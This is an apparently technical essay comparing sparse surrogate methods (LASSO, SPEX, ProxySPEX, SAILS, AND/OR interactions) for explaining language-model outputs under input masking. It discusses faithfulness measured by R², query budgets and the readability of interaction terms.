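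The LASSO's λ was selected from 100 values by five-fold cross-validation, and each R² is an average over 1,000 new masks per example. Across the datasets and budgets, ProxySPEX was roughly 15 to 25% more faithful than the LASSO. Its lead grew with α, as the LASSO levelled off and ProxySPEX kept improving.

More queries would hardly have improved the LASSO's fit. For a 300-word review, raising α from 2 to 8 would increase a linear surrogate's R² by only about 0.02, according to the d/(n − d) approximation. With unlimited queries, the LASSO's R² would probably be close to what ridge regression achieved on texts of similar length in the SPEX experiments, which was 0.62 for reviews, 0.44 for DROP and 0.53 for HotpotQA.

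SPEX needs many queries relative to the length of the text. It did not beat the LASSO at small budgets and became competitive only at large α. In the earlier tests, Kang and colleagues found that SPEX often beat linear surrogates with as few as 1,344 queries, but those texts had only 16 to 31 inputs, so 1,344 queries corresponded to an α between about 9 and 21.

All these budgets are far larger than those used for context attribution. ContextCite's 32 to 256 queries for a 98-sentence context correspond to an α between 0.05 and 0.4. In that range, a linear surrogate might predict new masks better than one with interactions, because it has fewer coefficients to estimate. The plateau shows the LASSO's limits with thousands of queries, so it isn't a reason to add interaction terms to a surrogate fitted to 32.

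### Removing inputs

R² averages over masks that remove about half of the text, but users often want to know which few inputs matter most in the full text. *ProxySPEX* tests this by removing r inputs from the original and measuring

|f(all inputs) − f(after removal)| / |f(all inputs)|

For the LASSO, the removed inputs are those with the largest weights. For ProxySPEX, an optimisation program searches for the r inputs whose joint removal should change the surrogate's prediction the most. Both surrogates used the largest budget, α = 8.

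The sets chosen with ProxySPEX changed the output more on all four datasets, which accounts for the 20% advantage mentioned earlier. SPEX beat the LASSO only on the film reviews, because the budget was too small for it on the other datasets.

Both surrogates were fitted to texts with about half of their inputs missing. Only the surrogate with interaction terms can adjust its predictions for the full text, which probably explains part of its advantage. The comparison doesn't include a LASSO fitted to masks that remove only a few inputs, which would be a stronger baseline.

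Kang and colleagues ran a similar test but removed more inputs, three to seven from texts of 32 to 127 inputs. SPEX did better than the linear methods on all three tasks. In short reviews, the removals changed the logit by roughly 80 to 140% of its original value, but on DROP and HotpotQA, no method changed the score by more than about 1.5%. A method can therefore outperform the others on those two tasks without finding inputs that matter much to the answer.

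### Switching off attention heads

The same comparison is possible for parts of a model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. *ProxySPEX* examines three groups of 96 heads, from layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32. It switches a head off by setting its output to zero and scaling up the remaining heads in that layer to compensate.

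The model answered multiple-choice questions on American history from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. The output f was its accuracy on 120 of these questions. For each group of layers, the experimenters measured f for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about two and a half hours. They then used each surrogate to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the other 111 questions. For comparison, they also drew 5,000 random sets of the required size and kept the best.

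ProxySPEX gave the most accurate pruned model in all three groups of layers and at all three pruning levels. Lack of data doesn't explain why the LASSO was less accurate, because with 5,000 queries for 96 heads, sampling error adds only about 2% to the variance that a linear surrogate misses. In the ProxySPEX surrogates, interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variance in the later layers than in the earlier ones.

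The test set has only 111 questions, so an accuracy around 65% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. Nine wins out of nine are stronger evidence than any single difference, but the nine comparisons use the same questions, so they aren't independent.

These results are compatible with the finding by Shah and colleagues that weighted sums predict the effects of switching off parts of image classifiers. Their masks left 90 or 95% of components on, while the masks here left about half on. Functions that need several inputs at once look much more additive when masks remove few inputs, as the calculations for different values of p showed.

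*ProxySPEX* also revisits the CIFAR-10 datamodels, using the existing 300,000 networks and 60 test images. It gives examples of training images that interact but reports no R², so it doesn't show how much the interactions add to the datamodels' predictions.

### Why ContextCite reports better fits

Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe linear surrogates of language models as often quite faithful. Yet Kang and colleagues found linear R² values of about 0.5 or less on HotpotQA, a dataset both papers use. Both can be right because the experiments differ in several ways.

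| | Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues, HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained text | One sentence of a response | A whole answer, kept as short as possible |
| Output f | Log-odds of the sentence | Log-perplexity of the answer |
| Removing a sentence | Deletion | Replacement with placeholders |
| Queries | 32 to 256 | At least 16,128 |
| Measures of fit | Rank correlation, root mean squared error | R² |

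Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. A rank correlation of 0.7 would be consistent with an R² of about 0.5. The root mean squared error is in logits, so it can't be converted to R² without knowing how much the outputs varied. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also plot predicted against actual log-odds for randomly chosen examples, and the predictions follow the actual values well. But those examples come from news summaries, Natural Questions and TyDi QA, not from HotpotQA, where the questions are designed to require several facts.

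How well a linear surrogate fits probably depends a great deal on the task. A sentence in a summary often restates one sentence of the article, and the answer to a question about a single fact may depend on one or two sentences, so there is little room for interactions between sentences. Interactions can matter much more when a question requires combining or counting facts.

The fit also depends on the output scale. Suppose two sentences each add 4 to the log-odds of an answer, starting from −4. A weighted sum fits the log-odds perfectly. The log-probability rises from −4.02 to −0.69 with the first sentence, but only to −0.02 when the second is added, because it can't go above zero. On that scale, the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.82. Log-perplexity has the same R², because it is the negative log-probability divided by a constant. The effect is largest for short answers that the model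 is sure of.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) shows a similar effect of scale. It tests explanations of a 0.8-billion-parameter model by removing words in order of importance. On medical triage cases, where the model's probabilities were close to 0 or 1, removing the words ranked highest by a log-odds version of SHAP lowered the probability faster than removing those ranked highest by LIME or ordinary Kernel SHAP. On a task where the model was only moderately confident, LIME and Kernel SHAP did slightly better, as measured by the change in probability.

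How well a linear surrogate fits seems to depend at least as much on the task and the output scale as on whether the inputs are words or sentences. Within ContextCite, surrogates fitted worse with words than with sentences. But in the SPEX experiments, word-level surrogates fitted film reviews better than sentence-level surrogates fitted HotpotQA.

The R² measurements cover sentiment scores and short answers. The ContextCite results cover sentences in summaries and longer responses, and mostly use rank correlation. A user with a different kind of output can't assume that either set of results applies. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding back a few masks to check each surrogate with the linear datamodeling score. The same masks give R² without more queries.

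The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026. DistilBERT dates from 2019, and the Llama models used for the R² measurements date from 2024 and have at most 8 billion parameters. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a limited test of ContextCite on Llama-3-70B, with 32 masks per example, and it still beat the methods they compared it with. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to one prompt for GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, but they give no R² for it. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, an assessment from November 2026, relies on the 20% improvement in faithfulness that Kang and colleagues reported in 2025, not on a new measurement. Larger models may combine facts from more places in a text, which would lower the linear R², or they may recover better from missing text, which could raise or lower it. The existing measurements don't show which effect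 is stronger.

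## Sparse surrogates that include interactions

The simplest way to include an interaction in a LASSO surrogate is to give it its own column in the table X. For every pair of inputs, the experimenter multiplies the two centred mask columns, adds the product to X, and runs the same regression. The penalty then applies to the coefficients of both pairs and single inputs, and can set any of them to zero.

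This works very well for "Her acting never fails to impress". With the AND terms from the earlier analysis, the largest centred coefficients are 0.30 for "never" with "fails", 0.17 for "impress", and 0.12 each for "fails" with "impress" and for all three words. No other term exceeds 0.07. If the table has columns for triples as well as pairs, the LASSO with λ = 0.1 selects exactly these four terms. After a refit, they account for 97% of the variance, compared with 22% for the best weighted sum of single words.

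### A column for every group

The problem with including interactions is the number of columns they add. The last column of this table applies Wainwright's formula to a case where ten terms matter. The result is only a rough guide, because product columns are uncorrelated but not independent.

| Largest group allowed | Columns for 100 inputs | Queries needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 101 |
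| 2 (adds 4,950 pairs) | 5,050 | 182 |
| 3 (adds 161,700 triples) | 166,750 | 252 |
| 5 | 79,375,495 | 375 |

Going from single inputs to groups of five multiplies the number of columns by about 800,000 but the number of queries by less than four. Computation becomes the limit long before the number of queries does, because a table with 375 rows and 79 million columns has 30 billion entries. Kang and colleagues accept that listing every group is feasible when there are few inputs and the groups are small, and suggest that a more refined version of SPEX would switch to the plain LASSO in such cases.

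They also tested a similar method, ridge regression with a term for every group up to a given size. The table shows the R² values on new masks, with blank cells where there were too many groups to run.

| Texts | Single inputs | With pairs | With triples | With groups of four | SPEX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 16–31 words | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.98 | | 0.97 |
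| Reviews, 32–63 words | 0.68 | 0.90 | | | 0.93 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 0.29 | 0.53 | | | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.72 | | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.45 | 0.59 | | | 0.57 |

Pairs alone account for most of the improvement, and for the longest HotpotQA texts in the table they do slightly better than SPEX. There are no results for pairs above 63 inputs, although 100 inputs need only 5,050 columns. With the 31,488 queries that SPEX used at that length, the design matrix would take up about 1.3 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can handle. *ProxySPEX* also leaves out this baseline. The LASSO it compares against has no pairs, so the paper doesn't show how much adding them would have narrowed the gap.

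### Centred products or plain ones and zeros

The columns can also be products of plain ones and zeros. Such a column is 1 only when every input in the group is present, so its weight is an AND term. Whether the columns are plain or centred affects how sparse the surrogate is. The five-step argument with its extra remark takes two AND terms but 32 centred terms, because centring spreads the five-step AND over all 31 non-empty groups of its five inputs. Exclusive-or takes three AND terms but only one centred term.

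The main argument for centring is that uncentred columns overlap. At p = 0.5, the columns m1·m2 and m1 have a correlation of 0.58. Suppose the output is m1·m2 + m1·m3 + m1·m4. Regressing m1 on the three pair columns gives coefficients that add up to 1.04, just over the irrepresentable condition's limit. However many masks the experimenter draws, the LASSO will therefore give input 1 a weight of its own, which the model doesn't have. Centred columns are uncorrelated, so this can't happen with enough masks. Kang and colleagues find that the LASSO on centred terms typically fits better than regressions on AND terms.

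### Admitting a pair only with its members

The search takes less computation if it starts from the single inputs. If the LASSO selects 10 inputs out of 100, they form only 45 pairs and 120 triples. Bien, Taylor and Tibshirani built this idea into the penalty in *A Lasso for Hierarchical Interactions* (2013). The strong form of their method allows a pair a nonzero weight only if both of its members have one, while the weak form requires only one member to. A constraint enforces this by limiting the total size of an input's pair weights according to the size of its own weight, and it is relaxed to keep the problem convex.

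Applied strictly, such a rule never considers the pair in an exclusive-or, because neither member has a main effect. It also does badly on the film review. At λ = 0.1 the LASSO keeps only one single word, "impress", so the strong rule admits no pairs. The weak rule admits only pairs that contain "impress", which excludes the largest term, "never" with "fails". In the five-step argument the hierarchy holds perfectly, since all 31 groups have the same coefficient, but that coefficient is 0.031, so the search can't begin until λ is smaller than that.

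HSIC Lasso, which Yamada and colleagues published in 2014, uses no product terms. (HSIC is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of dependence.) For each input, it makes a table of how similar each pair of rows is in that input, and it makes another for the output. An L1 penalty then picks the few input tables whose weighted sum best matches the output table. This can pick out a column with a symmetric effect, such as x_1² with x_1 centred on zero, which an ordinary LASSO misses. The weights show that an input and the output are related but not how, so they give no additive formula for predicting f(m). Because the method compares inputs with the output one at a time, it also misses the coin-toss exclusive-or, where each input on its own is independent of the output.

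### SPEX: masks built like a code

SPEX can search for large coefficients on any group of up to about five inputs without listing the groups, because it chooses its masks instead of drawing them at random.

Each input gets a random code of b binary digits, and so does each of 2^b masks. A mask keeps an input if their codes have an odd number of ones in common. Take b = 2 and three inputs with codes 01, 10 and 11. The four masks then keep nothing, inputs 1 and 3, inputs 2 and 3, and inputs 1 and 2. In every one of them, input 3 is present exactly when one of inputs 1 and 2 is present without the other. So these masks can't separate the effect of input 3 from the interaction between inputs 1 and 2. Four outputs can only give four numbers, and one of those numbers is the sum of the two coefficients. (In this calculation Kang and colleagues code a removed input as 1 and a kept one as −1, which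 reverses the sign of the coefficients for odd-sized groups.)

With b = 8, the 256 masks give 256 sums, and the coefficient of every possible group falls into one of them. If only a few coefficients are large, most of the sums that contain a large coefficient will contain just one.

The next step is to find out which group that is. SPEX repeats all the masks with a chosen set of inputs flipped, so that kept becomes removed and removed becomes kept. A coefficient changes sign within its sum if its group contains an odd number of the flipped inputs. Say the coefficient of input 3 is 0.05 and that of the pair is 0.60:

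| Inputs flipped | Sum | Conclusion about the larger coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | |
| 1 | 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 | its group contains input 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 − 0.60 = −0.55 | its group contains input 2 |
| 3 | −0.05 + 0.60 = 0.55 | its group does not contain input 3 |

The dominant group is the pair of inputs 1 and 2. Flipping inputs one at a time would take 98 extra rounds for a 98-sentence context. SPEX instead flips whole sets of inputs, and 40 sets are enough when they are taken from a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code from digital communications.

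The smaller coefficients in a sum act as noise and can make some of the signs wrong. The code can correct these errors if the size of the group plus the number of wrong signs is at most five, so it can correct three wrong signs for a pair but none for a group of five. SPEX loosens this limit by treating the signs of sums close to zero as doubtful and trying both.

Two large coefficients sometimes land in the same sum, so SPEX uses three independent sets of codes. Once it has identified a group in one set, it subtracts the group's coefficient from the sums that contain it in all three. This may leave only one large coefficient in a sum that had two, which SPEX can then decode. It repeats the process until it can decode no more coefficients.

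For 98 inputs this takes 3 × 256 × 41 = 31,488 queries, counting the unflipped round. A smaller b needs fewer queries but puts more coefficients in each sum. With 100 large coefficients and b = 8, a given large coefficient has a 68% chance of being the only large one in its sum, and a 97% chance of this happening in at least one of the three sets. With b = 4 and 1,968 queries, the chance for a single set falls to 0.2%. This is probably why SPEX did worse than the LASSO at small budgets.

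SPEX chooses all its masks in advance, so the queries can run in parallel. But it can't use masks someone else has drawn, such as those used to train the 300,000 networks for the CIFAR-10 datamodels. It can also fail if the function has no sparse structure.

### ProxySPEX: boosted trees as an intermediate step

ProxySPEX uses coin-toss masks again. Its first surrogate is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each to the errors left by the ones before. The algorithm then extracts the interactions from the trees.

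A decision tree over masks is easy to convert into centred terms. Start at the bottom. At a split on input i, let L be the formula for the branch where the input is removed and R the formula for the branch where it is present. The formula for the split is

(R + L)/2 + z_i·(R − L)/2

In the example where both sentences are required, the tree splits on sentence 1 and returns 0 if that sentence is missing. If it is present, the tree splits on sentence 2 and returns 0 or 4, and this second split converts to 2 + 2·z_2. The top split then gives (1 + z_2) + z_1·(1 + z_2) = 1 + z_1 + z_2 + z_1·z_2, the same four terms as before. The formula for a set of trees is the sum of their formulas. Because each path through a tree of depth 3 meets at most three inputs, such trees can't contain an interaction of order four.

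*ProxySPEX* chooses the tree depth (3, 5 or unlimited), the number of trees (500 to 5,000) and the learning rate by five-fold cross-validation. It then keeps the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough to match the faithfulness of the full set for film reviews and for captioned photographs. An optional last step re-estimates these coefficients by regression on the original outputs, if that lowers the cross-validation error. The settings include an L1 penalty, presumably for this regression. If so, the LASSO is used at the end to choose among a few hundred product terms instead of millions.

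Tree-fitting algorithms search for interactions in steps. They choose the split that reduces the error most, usually on the input with the largest main effect, and then choose the best next split within each branch. This suits "staircase" functions such as x_1 + x_1·x_2 + x_1·x_2·x_3, where each interaction builds on a smaller term.

A tree is less restrictive than a hierarchical penalty, as the film review shows. Adding "fails" changes the score by only −0.02 on average over all masks. But once the tree has split on "impress", the effect of adding "fails" is 0.23 where "impress" is present and −0.26 where it is missing, so the tree can split on "fails" and then on "never".

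For a context of 98 sentences, the budgets in the *ProxySPEX* experiments range from 1,300 to 5,200 queries. ProxySPEX needed about a tenth as many queries as SPEX for the same faithfulness. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the whole procedure was only about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with CLIP. The speedup would be larger for a bigger model, where queries take up most of the time.

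### How often interactions form a hierarchy

The method relies on groups with large coefficients having sub-groups with large coefficients too. To test this, *ProxySPEX* takes the k largest coefficients of a function. For each one, it removes each member of the group in turn and records the share of the resulting sub-groups whose coefficients are also among the k largest. The average share was above 80% in both tasks tested, film reviews and captioned photographs, with 20 examples of each.

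The five largest coefficients for the review line have an average score of 0.63. The constant scores 1 by convention. "Impress" also scores 1, because leaving it out gives the empty group, whose coefficient is the constant. The pair "never" and "fails" scores 0, because neither word is on the list alone. The pair "fails" and "impress" scores ½, and the triple of all three words scores ⅔.

Single inputs score 100% automatically once the constant is on the list. If half of the k coefficients belong to single inputs, an average of 80% means only 60% for the interactions. *ProxySPEX* reports two other measures that help address this problem. Nearly all the large coefficients could be reached by adding one input at a time without leaving the list. A smaller share had every sub-group on the list, and that share fell as k grew, but the results still favoured a hierarchy.

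A bigger limitation is that the hierarchy measurements don't cover DROP and HotpotQA, the tasks where a language model has to combine facts. The measurements required running SPEX until its R² exceeded 0.9, to identify the large coefficients. In the earlier experiments on these two tasks, SPEX's average R² never got that high. ProxySPEX fit them better than the LASSO did, which suggests some hierarchy but doesn't measure it.

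Boosted trees can struggle when there is no hierarchy. *ProxySPEX* includes a simulation with ten random groups of five inputs and no smaller terms. Boosted trees did poorly on it, even though a function with only ten coefficients is very sparse, because every first split looks useless, as it does in an exclusive-or. SPEX doesn't depend on a hierarchy and would be the better choice, though groups of five are at the limit of what its code can decode.

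### Separate formulas for separate regions

Another approach uses several weighted sums instead of one. SLIM, a 2020 method by Hu, Chen, Nair and Sudjianto, uses a tree to divide the data into regions and fits a simple additive surrogate to the explained model's outputs in each region.

An exclusive-or needs two regions, because input 2 has a weight of 1 where input 1 is missing and −1 where it is present. The five-step argument needs five. Four are defined by which of the first four steps is the first one missing. In the fifth region, all four are present and the fifth step has a weight of 1. People can read such rules easily, but each region has less data. Only 1 mask in 16 keeps the first four steps, so 32 queries would leave two for the region where the fifth step matters.

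Regions work less well for products of continuous columns. Let the explained model return x_1·x_2, where both columns are independent and centred on zero and x_1 is spread evenly over its range. A single weighted sum has an R² of 0. Cutting the range of x_1 into K equal regions, each with its own weight for x_2, gives

R² = 1 − 1/K²

Two regions reach 0.75, four reach 0.94, and ten reach 0.99. A reader of the ten-region surrogate must work out from its ten weights that they lie on a straight line.

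### Curves instead of straight lines

For tables of real values, part of what a linear surrogate misses may be curvature and not interaction. Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and others proposed in 2018 to approximate a model's predictions by a sum of curves, one per column:

g(x) = b0 + g1(x_1) + g2(x_2) + … + gd(x_d)

A sum of single-variable curves can distinguish curvature from interactions. When a linear surrogate has an R² of 0.67, replacing it with a sum of curves raises R² to 1 if the missing term is x_1², but leaves it at 0.67 if the missing term is x_1·x_2. This doesn't help with masks, because a variable that is only on or off can't have a curved effect.

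Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, use sums of curves to study the interactions themselves. The user picks one column, say x_1, and the method cuts its range into intervals. For each row, it queries the model at both ends of the row's interval, with the other columns unchanged, and divides the difference by the interval's width. The result is the local slope of the output in x_1. If the model is

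x_1³ + x_2 + 0.5·x_1·x_2

then the slope is 3·x_1² + 0.5·x_2. Within a narrow interval the first part hardly changes, so any variation in the slope between rows must come from an interaction with x_1. SAILS fits a sum of curves in the other columns to the slopes in each interval. A flat curve means that the column doesn't interact with x_1.

Comparing the curves across intervals shows the kind of interaction. If the curves are all the same, the interaction is linear in x_1. If they have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a product of two functions, one for each column. SAILS draws a single curve in these two cases and a family of curves otherwise.

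Heiß and colleagues applied this to a boosted-tree model of electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, which had an R² of 0.92 on test data. They found that all six other columns interact with the solar radiation column. Low radiation raised predicted use on cold days, when people need both light and heat, and high radiation raised it on hot days, when they need cooling. The curves fitted the slopes with an average R² of 0.96.

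In simulations with independent columns and only pairwise interactions, SAILS detected and classified interactions almost perfectly. With correlated columns and three-way interactions, classification got worse but detection remained good. SAILS needs two queries per row for each column of interest, and it produces a set of plots showing how that column interacts. Heiß and colleagues do not aim to approximate the whole model, and SAILS gives no formula for the prediction.

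The same idea works with masks. We can record the output with and without one word, while randomly masking the others, and fit a LASSO to the differences. The weights are that word's pair interactions. For "fails" in the film review, they would be 1.19 for "never" and 0.49 for "impress". With 98 inputs, this regression has 97 columns, whereas a table of all pairs has 4,753, so checking an input that already looks suspicious takes little compute.

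### A few ANDs and ORs

Two studies from 2026 go further and match a language model's output on every possible mask. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*, choose ten words in a prompt, leave the rest in place, and query the model on all 1,024 ways of masking those ten. The output is the log-odds of a particular next word.

They describe these outputs with AND terms and with OR terms, which count when at least one word in a group is present. OR terms describe redundancy more compactly, since two interchangeable sentences need three AND terms (m1 + m2 − m1·m2) but only one OR term. The method splits each output into an AND part and an OR part and chooses the split that minimises the sum of the absolute weights. The LASSO uses the same penalty, but here the formula has to match the outputs almost exactly, and the penalty is used to choose among the many formulas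 that do. The tolerance for each output is 1% of the difference between the outputs for the full prompt and the fully masked one.

Lou and colleagues report that a prompt typically yields 50 to 150 interactions of noticeable size. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply the same technique to multiple-choice questions and find that the strongest 3 to 5% of the terms nearly reproduce the model's outputs on all masks.

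Both papers present a theorem that the full set of terms always matches the model. The theorem is true, but it holds for any list of numbers, even random ones, because there are at least as many terms as outputs. Only the sparsity is informative. The example question that Qin and colleagues describe has 13 words, which gives 8,192 masks and 16,384 possible terms, so the top 3 to 5% is about 490 to 820 terms. For ten words, 50 to 150 terms compress 1,024 outputs into a list about a tenth as long. That is real structure, but a weighted sum of ten words has only 11 numbers, and Lou and colleagues don't say how closely it would match the model. The surrogate also can't be tested on new masks, because the method has used them all.

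These lists are also unstable. Qin and colleagues made trivial changes to the prompt's formatting, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers", and extracted the interactions again. When the model's answer changed, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and under 7% kept their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most of the strong interactions changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. Interactions among a few words were more stable than those among many.

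This is partly because an AND term for k words is a sum of 2^k outputs with alternating signs. If a new layout shifts every output by a small independent amount, the term shifts by about √(2^k) times as much, which is 2 times for a pair and 32 times for ten words. The large AND groups may therefore reflect noise more than the model. Kang and colleagues abandoned AND terms in their search because of this amplification. Small shifts tend to cancel in centred coefficients, which are averages over all the masks.

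Lou and colleagues found something similar when they compared pairs of models on the same prompt. Two models shared between 2 and 22 interactions, while 58 to 78 belonged to one model only. The shared interactions involved smaller groups and had stronger effects. The others largely cancelled each other out, and Lou and colleagues regard them as closer to noise. Dropping them from the explanation could still make it less accurate on masked prompts, because they cancel on the full prompt, where every term counts, but may not once a mask switches some of them off.

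### What the extra terms cost

The methods for masks compare as follows for a context of 98 sentences.

| Surrogate | Queries | Largest group | Terms in the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASSO on single inputs | 32 to 256 | 1 | at most 98 |
| LASSO with pairs | hundreds to thousands | 2 | depends on λ |
| ProxySPEX | about 1,300 to 5,200 | depth of the trees | about 200 |
| SPEX | 1,968 to 31,488 | about 5 | 36 to 370 |
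| AND and OR terms | 2^98 (1,024 for ten words) | all inputs | 50 to 150 for ten words |

None of these methods has been shown to estimate interactions from a few dozen queries, so with that few there is little choice but to leave interactions out. Kang and colleagues found that even with 1,344 queries for texts of 16 to 31 inputs, regressions with all triples or groups of four often had too little data to fit well. With a few thousand queries and up to about 100 inputs, the LASSO with pairs is the natural first choice because it uses standard software and its terms are easy to explain. ProxySPEX is worth the added complexity when R² on new masks is still low or when there are several hundred inputs. SPEX makes sense mainly when queries take very little compute or there is reason to doubt that the interactions are hierarchical.

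The gain in faithfulness also depends on the task. Among texts with 32 to 63 inputs, adding pairs raised R² more for film reviews than for HotpotQA.

### Is a list of 200 interactions an explanation?

People built sparse surrogates because a long list of weights is hard to understand. ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients for a review of 256 to 512 words, and many of them apply to groups of words. Such a list is harder to read than the weights it replaces. *ProxySPEX* acknowledges that interactions are harder to parse than single scores, and Kang and colleagues say much the same of SPEX.

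One reply is that nobody has to read the whole list. A computer can use all 200 terms to answer a narrow question, such as which three sentences to delete, and show the reader only those three. The surrogate is then a fast substitute for the model, and a good one if its R² is high. I think this reply succeeds, but it changes the surrogate's purpose, because the reader learns which sentences to delete without learning why deleting them matters.

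The other reply is to show only the strongest few terms, which is sometimes enough. One HotpotQA question, with a context of 128 sentences, was about the day of the week on which a certain magazine comes out, and identified the magazine only by an award nomination. The strongest three-sentence interaction SPEX found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. A list of scores for single sentences would not show that the three work together. The match was much looser over the whole dataset. SPEX's ten strongest interactions agreed with the annotations 6 to 9 percentage points more than those of other methods, but no method's rate was much above 30%.

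Kang and colleagues also explained wrong answers to a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. GPT-4o mini got it wrong 92.1% of the time. The interaction that pushed hardest towards the wrong answer combined both occurrences of "trolley" with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. For Llama-3.2-3B, which was right only 11.8% of the time, SPEX gave negative weights to many words in the last sentence of the problem, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This confirms that the sentence lowered accuracy, but not that any particular group of words in it was responsible.

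A reader can test a single pair with three more queries: leave out the first input, then the second, then both. For "never" and "fails", the outputs are 0.44 for the full sentence, −0.25 without "never", −0.62 without "fails" and 0.36 without both. The joint effect is

0.44 − (−0.25) − (−0.62) + 0.36 = 1.67

so the two words are worth far more together than separately. A group of k inputs takes 2^k queries including the original, which is still only 32 for a group of five.

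One five-way AND becomes 31 centred terms, so a list of 200 centred terms may hide a handful of simple rules. It is sensible to search with centred terms, which are less sensitive to noise, and then convert the result to ANDs and ORs for display. The conversion can magnify small errors in large groups, so the converted terms need checking on new masks.

An explanation should report the R² of the terms it displays. If a surrogate has 200 terms and an R² of 0.9, the ten terms displayed might reach 0.8 or 0.3 on their own. For the film review line, a list of four terms is short enough to read and reaches 0.97. If ten terms that include interactions do no better than ten single words, the interactions have made the explanation longer without making it more accurate.
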